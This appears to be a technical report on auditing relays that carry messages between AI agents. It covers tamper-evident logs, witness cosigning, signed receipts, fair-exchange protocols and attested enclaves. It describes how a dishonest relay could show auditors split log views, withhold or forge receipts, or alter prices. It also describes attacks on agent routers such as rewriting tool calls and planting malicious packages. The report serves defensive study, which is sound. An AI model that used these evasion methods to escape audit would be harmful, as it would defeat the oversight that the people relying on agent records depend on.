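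The 100% figures in the middle column apply to an attacker who alters records but leaves the stored hashes alone. An attacker who can also rebuild the hashes can produce a second valid history, which is in effect a fork. The system detected no forks until it compared them with roots published outside the system. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) reports a similar limit in NeuroSploit, a program that uses AI agents to test computer systems for weaknesses. Its tests covered altered, removed and reordered records, but detecting a complete rewrite depended on outside checkpoints, which had been designed but not built.

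The protection in Agent Flight Recorder adds little overhead. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the system completes a Merkle tree and signs its root after every 100 events. Sharif estimates that signing every record separately would add about 2 milliseconds per record. These timings come mostly from artificial workloads on a single computer, though a replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed a similar pattern.

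Each published root also includes the previous one, so deleting a whole batch of 100 records leaves a visible break in the chain. The operator can still rewrite the newest records until it publishes the next root. At one event per second, a new root is due every 100 seconds, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator could deliberately delay publication and that someone outside has to watch for this. The roots contain no messages, so if the operator loses or withholds the records, the auditor can prove that a log existed but can't read it.

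## How can an auditor know that everyone is shown the same log?

An auditor cannot tell from its own copy of a log whether the operator is showing someone else a different one. Auditors can check by comparing their checkpoints, requiring several independent witnesses to sign each checkpoint, or reading the checkpoints from a public place where everyone sees the same ones. Witnesses offer the most protection, but in 2026 many public witnesses were still test services.

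### Two histories of one order

Suppose A does not sign its orders. A offers $12.50 a unit, but R passes the order to B at $15.20. R keeps two logs that differ only at entry 5, and shows A's auditor the log with $12.50 and B's auditor the log with $15.20. Each auditor asks for an inclusion proof, and each proof matches the text its client kept. As the logs grow, R gives both auditors valid consistency proofs, which show that a newer checkpoint only adds to an older one. Both auditors report a sound log, but B sends a bill for $6,080 when A expects to pay $5,000.

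This is a split view. If A had signed the order, B would have rejected the changed price, but signatures do not prevent every split. If A later sent a signed cancellation, R could include it in the log for A's auditor and leave it out of the log for B's, and every signature in both logs would still be valid.

R can never merge the two logs, because any later checkpoint contains only one version of entry 5 and so extends only one of the logs. R therefore has to prevent the auditors from comparing checkpoints for as long as the auditors hold them.

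### Comparing checkpoints

A log's users can exchange checkpoints, a practice engineers call gossip. A's auditor sends its latest checkpoint by a route that R does not control to B's auditor, who compares it with their own. If both checkpoints cover eight entries but have different roots, R has signed two incompatible statements, and anyone with R's public key can confirm this.

If A's checkpoint covers five entries and B's covers eight, B's auditor can compute the root of the first five entries in its copy of the log and compare it with A's. An auditor without a full copy has to ask R for a consistency proof. If the first five entries differ, R cannot produce one, but it can pretend to be offline, which is suspicious but doesn't prove misconduct.

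Gossip takes very few resources, but the auditors must know about each other and have a way to communicate. Two companies with a contract can arrange this by email. An agent that met its trading partner through R an hour ago may have no other way to reach it, and R could drop any checkpoint sent through R.

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, describe a similar problem on the web, where an attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can block access to honest log servers indefinitely. They add that checks made afterwards leave the attacker time to act. Valsorda concludes in *Modern Transparency Logs* that gossip does not protect against a compromised system. Gossip is still a useful check between companies that know each other, partly because it can reveal that dishonest witnesses have allowed a log to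 show different versions to different parties.

### Having witnesses sign each checkpoint

With witness cosigning, the comparison happens before anyone relies on a checkpoint. In the design by Syta and colleagues, the operator sends each new statement to a group of independent witnesses and attaches their signatures. A client accepts the statement only if enough witnesses have signed it, and can check the signatures offline. To get a client to accept a false statement, someone who steals the operator's key must also control enough witnesses or show the statement to an honest witness.

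The CoSi system combines the witnesses' signatures into a single signature, typically smaller than 100 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Collecting the signatures individually became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

Today's public witnesses work in much smaller groups and sign separately. Many follow specifications from C2SP, a community project for cryptography. Under its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, R sends a witness the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed, a consistency proof and the new checkpoint. The witness then takes four steps:

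1. Check R's signature against the key on file for this log.
2. Check that the old size matches the last checkpoint it signed.
3. Verify the consistency proof between the two checkpoints.
4. Save the new checkpoint, then return a signature that includes the time.

If a witness has signed a checkpoint of the $12.50 log that covers entry 5, R cannot construct a consistency proof from that checkpoint to the $15.20 log. The witness then refuses to sign the $15.20 log's checkpoint and may keep R's signed request as possible evidence of misconduct.

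The witness must check the old size and save the new checkpoint as one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise, a witness that handled checkpoints of 8 and 10 entries at the same time could sign both but save the shorter one last. It would then have no record of entries 9 and 10, and R could get it to sign a different version of them.

Running a witness takes few resources because it stores only the latest checkpoint for each log. R has to wait for the witnesses' signatures. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a directory of people's encryption keys for which this wait is less than a second. The signatures also make each proof larger. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, another C2SP specification, recommends a type that resists quantum computers and takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older type. Four of the newer signatures would add nearly 10 kilobytes to every proof.

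### How many witnesses must sign

Suppose there are n witnesses, and auditors accept a checkpoint only if k of them have signed it. To get two conflicting checkpoints accepted, R needs k signatures on each, or 2k in total. Since there are only n witnesses, at least 2k − n of them must sign both. An honest witness never does that, so R needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. A witness whose key R has obtained counts as dishonest.

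With n = 5 and k = 4, splitting the log takes at least 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 dishonest witnesses. Those three could sign both checkpoints while R shows the $12.50 log to one honest witness and the $15.20 log to the other. However, two witnesses can halt the log by refusing to sign, because that leaves only three signatures. In general, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to halt a log.

| Signatures required from five witnesses | Dishonest witnesses needed to split the log | Refusals needed to halt it |
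|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a log has n witnesses and requires signatures from k of them. If f witnesses might either sign falsely or refuse to sign, the log needs both f < 2k − n and k ≤ n − f. Together these give n > 3f, so the log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses. Five witnesses can therefore withstand one such failure, and 3,001 could withstand 1,000. Syta and colleagues cite the same bound from research on agreement between unreliable computers.

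An operator may choose a lower threshold to keep the log running when witnesses are offline. Valsorda gives the example of accepting any three signatures out of ten. R could then show one history to three honest witnesses and another to three different ones. To catch this, auditors need signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any three witnesses a client relied on must then include one of those eight. In general, if clients accept any k signatures out of n, auditors need n − k + 1, plus one for each dishonest witness they want to allow for. Benjamin and colleagues apply the same logic to web certificates, saying that if browsers accept any one of three cosigners, auditors should check all three.

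These calculations assume that the witnesses are independent of the operator. Valsorda's keyserver requires two signatures out of three, from witnesses run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, which is Valsorda's own organisation and also runs the keyserver. Since 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, one dishonest witness is enough for a split, so a dishonest operator in that position could pair its own witness with Google's for one history and with Mullvad's for another. Nothing suggests that Geomys has done so, and an auditor could rule it out by requiring both outside signatures and checking that clients do the same.

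### False entries and old checkpoints

Witnesses check how a log grows, but not the content of its entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of witnesses for a log of firmware (the software built into devices), who cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate. If R keeps a single log that records the order at the false price of $15.20, every honest witness will sign it. But R must then show that price to A's auditor too, who can compare it with A's copy.

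A witness also cannot supply a missing entry, because it never held the log's entries. Benjamin and colleagues contrast it with a mirror, which keeps a copy of the log's contents and can serve them if the operator refuses. Mirrors cost more to run and may take longer to sign. For agents' messages, using a mirror would also give another company a copy of every log entry.

R can delay detection without creating a split. Sigsum (2021), a project for logging signatures, describes how an operator could keep giving an auditor an old checkpoint. Suppose R adds a false order as entry 9, and B relies on a checkpoint that includes it, while R keeps showing A's auditor the checkpoint with only the first eight entries. Both checkpoints belong to the same valid history, so the auditor has no conflicting signatures to present later.

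The witnesses' signatures include the time, so A's auditor can reject a checkpoint whose signatures are too old. An honest witness that has signed a checkpoint with nine entries will not later sign one with eight, so if four of five signatures are required, R would again need three dishonest witnesses to get new signatures on the old checkpoint. Valsorda's keyserver gets a new checkpoint signed at least once a day, even when nobody has added an entry, so a checkpoint more than a day old should raise suspicion. The original code did not check for old checkpoints, and adding the check took about 15 lines.

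Auditors sometimes need more signatures than clients do, as in the example with ten witnesses. The C2SP witness protocol does not yet specify how auditors should get the extra signatures.

### Timestamps and public blockchains

R could instead send its checkpoints to a timestamping service, which signs each one together with the current time. This prevents R from inventing the $15.20 history a month later and claiming it existed all along. Mih (2026) calculates in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* that R could still backdate an entry by up to the longest interval between checkpoints plus the time the service takes to confirm one. With hourly checkpoints and a one-minute delay, that would be 61 minutes.

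A timestamping service does not compare the checkpoints it receives, so R can keep two logs from the start and get valid timestamps for both. Mih therefore treats a timestamp as evidence that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, but not as evidence that it extends the previous one. The auditor also has to trust the service, since anyone who steals its key can issue backdated timestamps.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so everyone who reads it should see the same entries. Agent Flight Recorder, described earlier, relied on this to detect forks.

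Even if R publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain, it can post both roots and direct each auditor to a different one. The parties therefore have to agree in advance where on the blockchain R will post its checkpoints, and treat two conflicting checkpoints as a violation. They also need to read the blockchain independently of R, and someone still has to check that each checkpoint extends the previous one.

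R usually pays a fee for each entry on a public blockchain and has to wait for confirmation. Publishing less often saves money but leaves more of the latest messages unprotected.

### When the log is private

Anyone can inspect a public certificate log, but a company will rarely want to publish its agents' orders. Mih's Internet-Draft proposes a design for private logs, including logs of agents' receipts, in which the operator keeps the entries and only checkpoints go to witnesses.

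According to Mih, a checkpoint reveals only how many entries the log has and how often the operator issues checkpoints. The operator can hide the true number of entries by adding dummy ones. But the witness also needs a consistency proof, which can contain the hash of a single entry, such as t5 in the last section's example. If the order is short and predictable, the witness could hash likely prices until one matched. The later section on confidential audits covers ways to prevent this.

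The draft requires any operator that chooses to publish checkpoints to declare a maximum interval between them, so that witnesses can notice a missing one. The operator must also name its witnesses, and its own witness does not count. It may not present entries added since the last witnessed checkpoint as protected by witnesses.

The companies behind A and B could also each run a witness, with both signatures required (n = k = 2). R could then show people different logs only if both witnesses were dishonest, so each company would have to trust only its own witness. But either company could halt the log, perhaps in the middle of a dispute.

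Even then, R could start a second log under another name and send B's auditor there. Witnesses would treat the two logs as unrelated and sign both. Mih acknowledges that the design cannot show that an operator runs only one log. A and B should therefore write the log's name and public key into their agreement.

WhatsApp already uses an outside auditor for a log with private contents. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, describes how the internet company Cloudflare checks each update to WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys. Cloudflare confirms that the updates form one valid sequence, without seeing names, phone numbers or keys.

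WhatsApp is meant to publish an update every 30 seconds. When publication failed, the backlog made the proofs six times larger, which exceeded the capacity Cloudflare had initially planned. Signing stopped during some incidents and resumed after they were resolved. With one auditor, n and k are both 1, so a single failure can halt signing, and a dishonest auditor could allow different people to be shown different logs.

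### Witnesses in use in 2026

An operator no longer has to recruit every witness itself, because the Witness Network maintains open lists of logs that participating witnesses add automatically. Valsorda submitted a short entry with the keyserver's name, key, expected traffic and contact address, and several witnesses began accepting its checkpoints. A company that did the same for a private message log would reveal the log's existence but not its contents.

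Several of these witnesses are not meant for production use. Transparency.dev lists a development witness from Google's TrustFabric team that nobody should rely on, a more stable staging witness for trials, and a production witness still in preparation. IPng Networks, which runs certificate logs, offers a testing witness and a staging witness but has set no launch date for its production witness. IPng tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, so capacity does not seem to be the obstacle.

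Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users may well encounter bugs and that outages do not trigger phone alerts. The keyserver relies on this witness and Google's development witness, so at least two of its three witnesses are trial services.

There can also be fewer independent witnesses than devices. Transparency.dev reports that custodians have installed 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated computers with open-source hardware and software. But it describes TrustFabric as the single organisation whose reputation backs them. An auditor worried about TrustFabric should therefore be cautious about counting them as 15 separate witnesses.

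Sigsum has moved beyond trials. According to Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum*, the system's first built-in production policy uses witnesses from three companies: Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad also run the policy's two logs, so each log has only two witnesses that its operator doesn't run.

Sigstore, which logs software signatures, has moved more slowly. In *Rekor v2 GA*, the project said it would soon build witnessing into the new version of its log. That version is available, but Sigstore later decided to keep the older one as the default for the foreseeable future.

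Cosigning may become much more widely used through web browsers. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) describes Google's plan to test certificates that carry signatures from the issuer and at least one approved mirror. Google plans to start production use in 2027. Because Chrome will accept a signature from any one approved mirror, auditors will have to compare all the mirrors to detect a split.

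## How can signatures and receipts show that a message arrived as it was sent?

If A signs the order and B signs a receipt for it, anyone who holds both can check that B received what A sent, whatever R did in between. A missing receipt is much harder to interpret, because R may say it delivered the order while B says nothing came. R and B cannot settle that dispute by exchanging signatures with each other, so they need a third party that both trust.

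### The basic exchange

A's signature lets B detect a changed price, but tells A nothing about what happened to the order, so R and B have to sign something too. Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou (2002), in *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols*, distinguish evidence of origin, which the receiver keeps, from evidence of receipt, which the sender keeps. With a relay in the middle, A also needs evidence that the relay took the message. The exchange has four steps:

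1. A writes the order in canonical form, with the names of A and B, a sequence number and the time. A signs all of this and sends it to R.
2. R checks the signature, then signs a receipt with the order's hash, its sequence number and the time, and returns the receipt to A.
3. R forwards the order to B with A's signature attached.
4. B checks the signature, the recipient's name and the sequence number, then signs a receipt with the same hash and sends it to A.

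If the signed text doesn't name B, R could pass the order to a different seller, and A's signature would still verify. B's receipt should state that B received the order, so that nobody can present the receipt as B's acceptance of the price.

B's receipt may have to travel back through R. R can't forge it, but can hold it back, so B should also send a copy by another route if there is one. An auditor can then compare the signed items:

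| What the auditor finds | Whom it implicates |
|---|---|
| A's order, R's receipt and B's receipt have the same hash | Nobody; B received what A sent |
| R's receipt has a different hash from A's order | R, unless R has an order signed by A that matches the receipt |
| B's receipt has a different hash from A's order | B, unless B has an order signed by A that matches the receipt; R may have changed the order, but B should then have rejected it |
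| A signed two different orders with the same sequence number | A, or someone who has A's key |
| R signed a receipt, but R's log does not contain the order | R |
| B signed a receipt but denies receiving the order | B, or someone who has B's key |
| R signed a receipt, but there is none from B | Nobody yet; the fault may lie with R, B or the network |
| A has a signed order but no receipts | Nobody; A may never have sent it |

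The exceptions for R and B protect them against a dishonest A. A could send order 5 at $12.50, collect both receipts, then sign another order 5 at $11.50 and accuse R and B of raising the price. They can answer by producing the first order, which A signed, so both should keep every signed order they handle.

### Agreeing on the bytes to sign

Agents often exchange data as JSON, a text format made of named fields. These two lines describe the same order:

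```
{"price": 12.50, "units": 400}
{"units":400,"price":12.5}
```

A program would read the same price and quantity from both lines, but the bytes differ, so the hashes do too. A relay that reads a JSON message and writes it out again may change the spacing or field order as a side effect. If A had signed the exact bytes of the first line and B received the second, the signature would fail verification.

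*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form that avoids this. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, writes each number in one fixed way and encodes the result as UTF-8, a standard way of turning text into bytes. Both lines become `{"price":12.5,"units":400}`. A converts the message to this form before signing it, and B does the same before checking the signature, so the message can be sent in any layout.

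This only helps if B's programs read the message in the same way as each other. Suppose R adds a second price:

```
{"price":12.50,"price":13.50,"units":400}
```

If a field name appears twice in a JSON message, one parser (the part of a program that reads the text) may keep the first value and another the last. Suppose B's signature checker keeps the first and B's ordering system keeps the last. The checker reads $12.50 and accepts A's signature, but the ordering system books the goods at $13.50. Rundgren and colleagues forbid duplicate names. They also require the receiver to check that the JSON follows the rules before verifying the signature, and to stop if any check fails. B can also pass only the checked data to the ordering system, so that no second program reads R's original text.

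Large numbers create another gap. RFC 8785 treats JSON numbers as double-precision values, a 64-bit format that cannot represent every integer above about 9 quadrillion. Order number 9007199254740993, for example, becomes 9007199254740992, so R could swap one for the other without breaking the signature. Rundgren and colleagues direct applications to write such numbers as text in quotation marks, and note that systems handling money would presumably avoid this number format as well. But the canonical form does not change quoted text, so A and B must also agree on the number of decimal places.

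Quoted text can still cause a false alarm. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a field that contains "055". A program that keeps the field as text writes it back unchanged, but one that converts it to a number while reading the message writes "55". The same program may add ".000" to the seconds in a time. Either change breaks the signature although nobody tampered with the message. Programs can avoid this by converting such fields only after checking the signature. An auditor who finds a failed signature should rule out this kind of error before blaming R, which is easier if the parties kept the original bytes.

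The alternative is to sign a fixed encoding of the exact bytes, as the JSON Web Signature standard does. This avoids a canonical form, but the signed data no longer looks like ordinary JSON, which makes logs harder to read. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official internet standard, so A and B should name it in their agreement rather than assume the other uses it.

### When R claims delivery and B denies it

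Suppose R gave A a receipt on Monday, but the goods have not arrived by Friday. R says it delivered the order, and B says nothing came. R may never have forwarded the order, or the network may have lost it. B may have received it and refused to sign, or B may have signed a receipt that R is holding back. A has the same evidence in every case. R and B may even both be honest, because, as *Multi-Party Nonrepudiation* (Onieva, Zhou and Lopez, 2008) points out, a network failure can leave two parties with different views of what happened.

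If R withholds the order until B signs for it, B has to sign for a message it has not seen, and R could take the receipt and deliver nothing. If R delivers first, B can read the order, wait to see whether the market price rises, and then decide whether to admit having received it. Adding an acknowledgement of the receipt, and another of that acknowledgement, does not help, because a party can stop responding once it has everything it needs.

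Trading a message for a receipt is a problem of fair exchange, in which either both parties get what they were promised or neither gets anything useful. Nenadic, Zhang and colleagues, in *RSA-based Certified Delivery of E-Goods Using Verifiable and Recoverable Signature Encryption*, cite a 1980 result by Even and Yacobi that no deterministic protocol (one that leaves nothing to chance) lets two parties exchange items fairly over the internet. Part of the difficulty is that messages can take any length of time to arrive. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, explain that a party waiting for a reply cannot tell whether the other side has stopped or the network is slow.

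A time limit on messages would remove that uncertainty, but fair exchange would still require a participant that everyone trusts in advance. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved this for synchronous systems, where messages arrive within a known time. R cannot be that participant because it is a party to the dispute.

### What a trusted third party adds

Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, use a trusted third party but try to keep its part small. Call it T. Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, set out the steps:

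1. A encrypts the order with a key K, then signs the encrypted order and a label that identifies the exchange. A sends all of this to B, but not K.
2. B, who cannot read the order yet, signs a receipt for the encrypted version and its label.
3. A signs K and the label and sends them to T.
4. T signs a statement containing K, the label and both names, and puts it in a directory from which A and B can fetch it.

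A needs B's receipt and T's statement to prove delivery. B needs the same statement and A's signature from the first step to prove that A sent the order. Neither can complete a proof until T publishes the statement, after which both can. R could carry the first two messages without being able to read the order or change it unnoticed. But the directory is public, so R could later fetch K and decrypt its copy. Keeping the order confidential would require a directory that only A and B can read.

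Bella and Paulson checked the protocol with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their model allowed any number of parties, who could run several exchanges at once and abandon any of them. They proved that each side's evidence supports these conclusions, except that A's evidence shows only that B could fetch the key, not that B did. The contract between A and B should therefore specify that making the key available counts as delivery. B still has a reason to fetch the key, because B needs T's statement to prove anything against A.

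Kim, Park and Baek object in *Improving Fairness and Privacy of Zhou-Gollmann's Fair Non-repudiation Protocol* that the outcome still depends on whether A sends the key K to T. After getting B's receipt, A could watch the market and send K only if $12.50 still looked like a good price. In the meantime, neither side would have a complete proof to take to a judge, but A alone would decide whether the order took effect. A deadline in the text that A and B sign would limit the wait.

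T can also help with disputes about lateness. Pagnia and colleagues note that only the receiver knows when a message arrived, and the receiver cannot convince anyone else that it came too late. If T records when it published K, A and B can agree to treat that as the time of delivery.

In the 1996 protocol, T takes part in every exchange, which could be a burden for a busy relay. *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) describes a variant that involves T only when one side cannot get its evidence from the other. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a similar protocol for exchanging signatures, in which either party can force a fair and timely end without the other's cooperation. With these protocols, T has little to do if most deliveries go smoothly.

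Companies that trade regularly may accept a weaker form of fairness. Pagnia and colleagues call an exchange weakly fair if, when it fails, an honest party can prove to an outside arbiter that it followed the protocol. A contract could require R to send A, within a minute, either B's receipt or a signed notice that delivery failed. If A got neither, R would be liable, whoever caused the problem. A still wouldn't know whether B had seen the order, but it would know within a minute that it needed to contact B some other way.

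### PeerReview: committing everyone to their logs

B's receipt shows that B received one order, but B could still leave that order out of the log it later shows an auditor. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, tie receipts to logs. Every party keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and each message or receipt commits its signer to the log so far. When R forwards the order to B, it works as follows:

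1. R adds a "send" entry for the order to its log, and signs the entry's number and the new chain hash.
2. R sends B the order, that signature and the previous chain hash. B recomputes the new hash from these, which confirms that R's entry records this order.
3. B adds a "receive" entry containing R's signature to its own log. B then returns a signed copy of its new chain hash as the receipt.

R's signed hash serves as a checkpoint, so R cannot later remove the order without being noticed. B also cannot invent a message from R, because the entry would lack R's signature.

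To detect split views, everyone who receives a signed chain hash passes it to a group of nodes (participating computers) assigned to check the signer. Haeberlen and colleagues call these nodes witnesses, but the nodes act as auditors because they read the log's entries as well as its hashes. The nodes request all entries between the oldest and newest signed hashes they hold, and check that every other signed hash belongs to the same chain.

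The auditors then replay the log by running a reference copy of R's software on the messages R received and comparing its output with the messages R sent. If R received a price of $12.50 and sent $13.50, the replay exposes the change even if R logged both prices accurately. If R's software uses only the address, R can give the auditors a hash in place of the message body, so they do not need to read the order.

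Replay requires software that always produces the same output from the same input. A relay that copies messages or converts them by fixed rules can meet this condition if it logs details such as the time of each event. Replay is poorly suited to the decisions of A and B, and to relays that use a language model to rewrite messages, which a later section covers.

In PeerReview, auditors expose a party only with proof that anyone can check, such as two signed hashes that cannot both belong to one chain. If a party does not answer, they only suspect it, and they withdraw the suspicion when it answers. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by the same researchers, discusses resolving disputes in which two nodes accuse each other of failing.

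In the dispute over delivery, R would send the signed order to B's auditors, who would pass it on to B. If B acknowledged it, the order would have arrived, though perhaps days late. If B had already signed for it, B could send the old receipt again. If B stayed silent, the other parties would suspect B and could refuse to deal with it until it answered. The procedure gets the order delivered or isolates B, but it cannot establish whether R sent the order on Monday.

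Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on a shared email service by making three nodes deny that they held a stored item. The system exposed all three after their first false answer, even though the node that had stored the item and the node that asked for it were never online at the same time. A relay that accepted an order and later denied having it would be in much the same position.

The guarantee requires that, for every party, either the party itself or at least one of its auditors is honest. If a party and all its auditors are dishonest, its faults can go unnoticed, though an honest party still cannot be falsely exposed. R and B could also hide an agreement between themselves as long as it did not affect any message to an honest party.

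Signing adds little delay by internet standards. On the hardware of 2007, it helped raise the average time for an empty request to a file server from 78 microseconds to 1.6 milliseconds. Auditing adds more overhead, and with five auditors per node, traffic in the email test rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. If the auditors must catch every fault, traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limited the system to hundreds of nodes. That would be enough for a group of companies trading through one relay, but they would all have to run the software and open their logs to each other's auditors.

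### Sello: receipts that go straight to the owner

*Notarized Agents* proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt and publishes it in encrypted form for the agent's owner. The receipt does not pass through the agent or the relay, so neither can alter or withhold it.

In the example, B is the service and the buyer is A's owner. A carries an authorisation token, a signed pass that it shows to each service it calls. The token contains the buyer's public encryption key and may list the logs that the buyer will search. When A's order arrives, B takes six steps:

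1. Check the issuer's signature on the token and read the buyer's encryption key from it.
2. Carry out the request or refuse it.
3. Write a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the reply, the result and the time.
4. Encrypt the receipt so that only the buyer can read it.
5. Sign the encrypted receipt together with a readable header, which contains a hash of the token and the address of the log.
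6. Submit the result to the log, a Merkle tree with cosigned checkpoints, and get an inclusion proof back.

R cannot replace the buyer's encryption key with its own, because that would invalidate the issuer's signature on the token. To find the receipts, the buyer hashes the token and searches the log for that value. For each match, the buyer checks the log's address and the inclusion proof, looks up B's public key in a registry, verifies B's signature and decrypts the receipt. The log operator could omit some matches from the search results, a problem discussed in the later section on missing messages.

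The buyer can then compare the request hash in the receipt with A's copy of the order. If R changed the price, the hashes will differ. But Sello does not require A to sign each request, so the mismatch alone does not show whether R changed the order or B misreported it. R also sees the token whenever it carries one of A's requests in readable form. Unless B asks for further proof of identity, R could use the token to place its own order and B would honestly sign a receipt for it, though the buyer would see that receipt. If A also signed every order, B could reject R's order, and B would need A's signature to justify any price in its receipts.

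### Sello's measured cost

A signed and encrypted receipt takes 467 bytes, however long the request is, because it contains only hashes of the request and reply. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28 milliseconds. At that rate, a service handling 1,000 calls a second would use nearly half a processor core to make receipts. A buyer could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

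These times come from a mock log running inside the same program, so they leave out network delay, the time a real log takes to add an entry, and the wait for witnesses to sign. *Notarized Agents* suggests that services answer the agent at once and submit the receipt in the background. The agent would then not have to wait, but a service that crashed before submitting would lose the receipt, much as PayPal's gateway lost usage records from its in-memory queue.

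### Collusion, replay and stolen keys

Sello's receipts are only as trustworthy as the services that sign them. If B colludes with whoever operates the agent, B can sign a receipt for something that never happened, and the receipt will pass every check. *Notarized Agents* suggests looking for receipts from other services that a real action would have involved. For example, a purchase might also leave receipts from a payment company and a delivery firm. If only B handles the order, there is no second receipt to compare.

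B could also replay an old event by encrypting and signing the same details again, and the new receipt would look different because encryption adds fresh random data. Under Sello's rule, the owner therefore counts receipts as one event if they have the same signing key, token, action, request hash, reply hash and time, rounded down to the second. This is a weak defence if B is dishonest, because B writes the time and can choose a later one. The rule would also merge two genuine, identical orders placed within the same second. Including A's sequence number in both the signed order and B's receipt would solve both problems.

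Someone who steals B's key can sign receipts as B and put any date on them. Sello therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the log added the entry, not on the date in the receipt. After B reports the theft, the registry lists a revocation time, and owners reject any receipt logged at or after it. Backdating a receipt doesn't help the thief unless the log's times are also false.

Forged receipts that reached the log between the theft and the revocation time still pass. A genuine receipt can fail if B signed it before that time but the log added it afterwards, which is more likely when services submit in the background. Owners may use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so a revocation can take a day to reach them. The registry is a file signed by a single operator, who could list a false key for B. *Notarized Agents* describes the registry as a stopgap. If the buyer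 loses its own key, all past receipts become unreadable.

### Why a service would sign

*Notarized Agents* reports zero adoption of Sello in 2026 and acknowledges that services have no reason to start using it. The paper compares seven other receipt schemes and lists all of them as lacking a signature from the called service. In several, the agent's own platform or a gateway run by the agent's operator signs instead, and the gateway's signature doesn't help when that gateway is the relay under audit. The comparison may be unfair to Signet, because the paper also describes a version of it in which the called server signs its responses with its own key.

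The paper suggests that services might adopt receipts if a law required them, if customers paid more for services that issued them, or if payment systems released money only to services that issued them. The last option seems to suit A's order best, because B already wants the buyer's $5,000 and could include a receipt when claiming it. Tying payment to receipts would also give B a reason to sign receipts for orders that A never placed, so the payment system should require A's signed order as well.

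## Can a relay's handling be checked without trusting the relay?

Yes, but the auditor must trust someone else instead. Attested hardware can prove which program a relay runs, if the auditor trusts the hardware's maker and whoever guards the machine. Signed records of each change a relay makes are as reliable as the people who sign them. Sending copies of a message through several relays works if most of them are honest. All three approaches suit relays that must read a message to do their job, but they leave very different evidence for an outside auditor.

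### Running the relay in attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. If R runs its forwarding program in an enclave, R's staff cannot read or alter the order while the program handles it.

A also needs to know which program is in the enclave, and can learn this through remote attestation. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded program, called the measurement, and uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign a statement containing the hash.

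The measurement shows which program is running, but not whether that program is honest. In AEGIS, the attested router that Xie and colleagues built, the operator signs the source code, build instructions and expected measurement and enters them in a public log. The client, or an auditor working for it, reads the code, builds the program and confirms that it gets the same measurement. It also checks the log's inclusion and consistency proofs. At the start of each session, a small program on the client's own machine then checks four things:

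1. The attestation's signature traces back to the hardware maker, and the enclave is not in debugging mode.
2. The measurement matches the audited program.
3. The attestation contains a random number that the client has just chosen, so it is not an old one.
4. The attestation contains a hash of the current connection's certificate, so the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.

The client sends its message only if every check succeeds. If R loads an altered program, the measurement differs, so a check fails and R never receives the message.

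AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which split the measurement into several values. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) recommends checking three of these values rather than just the first, and warns that the attestation does not cover the program image's metadata.

### What AEGIS blocked and what it cost

Only the forwarding code runs in the enclave. It copies requests and replies byte for byte and connects only to destinations written into the measured program. Logins, account selection and billing stay on R's ordinary server, which never has access to the text. R can still drop or delay a message, or choose among the approved destinations.

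Xie and colleagues tried four attacks: rewriting a tool call, substituting a malicious software package, attacking only when a chosen trigger appeared, and searching the traffic for passwords. All four succeeded against an ordinary router and none against AEGIS. AEGIS works by denying R's server access to the text, so the tests did not measure how well it detects attacks. That protection could disappear if the hardware failed or the enclave program had a flaw.

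AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code added 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The delay rose to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. A call to a language model takes about a second, so most users would not notice the difference.

The forwarding code is only 851 lines long, short enough to read. The researchers planted ten faults, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to audit the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. This is encouraging, but a dishonest author might hide a fault more carefully than the researchers did. The client also relies on shared components outside the 851 lines, such as the enclave toolkit and the software that builds the program.

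AEGIS is a poor fit for relays that must change messages, such as PayPal's gateway, which translates requests and removes personal data. If the enclave program rewrites messages, attestation shows only that this program ran, and the auditor has to judge whether its changes are correct. The auditor would also have more code to read. By one count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the most similar open-source gateway, which transforms requests inside its enclave, has 10,434.

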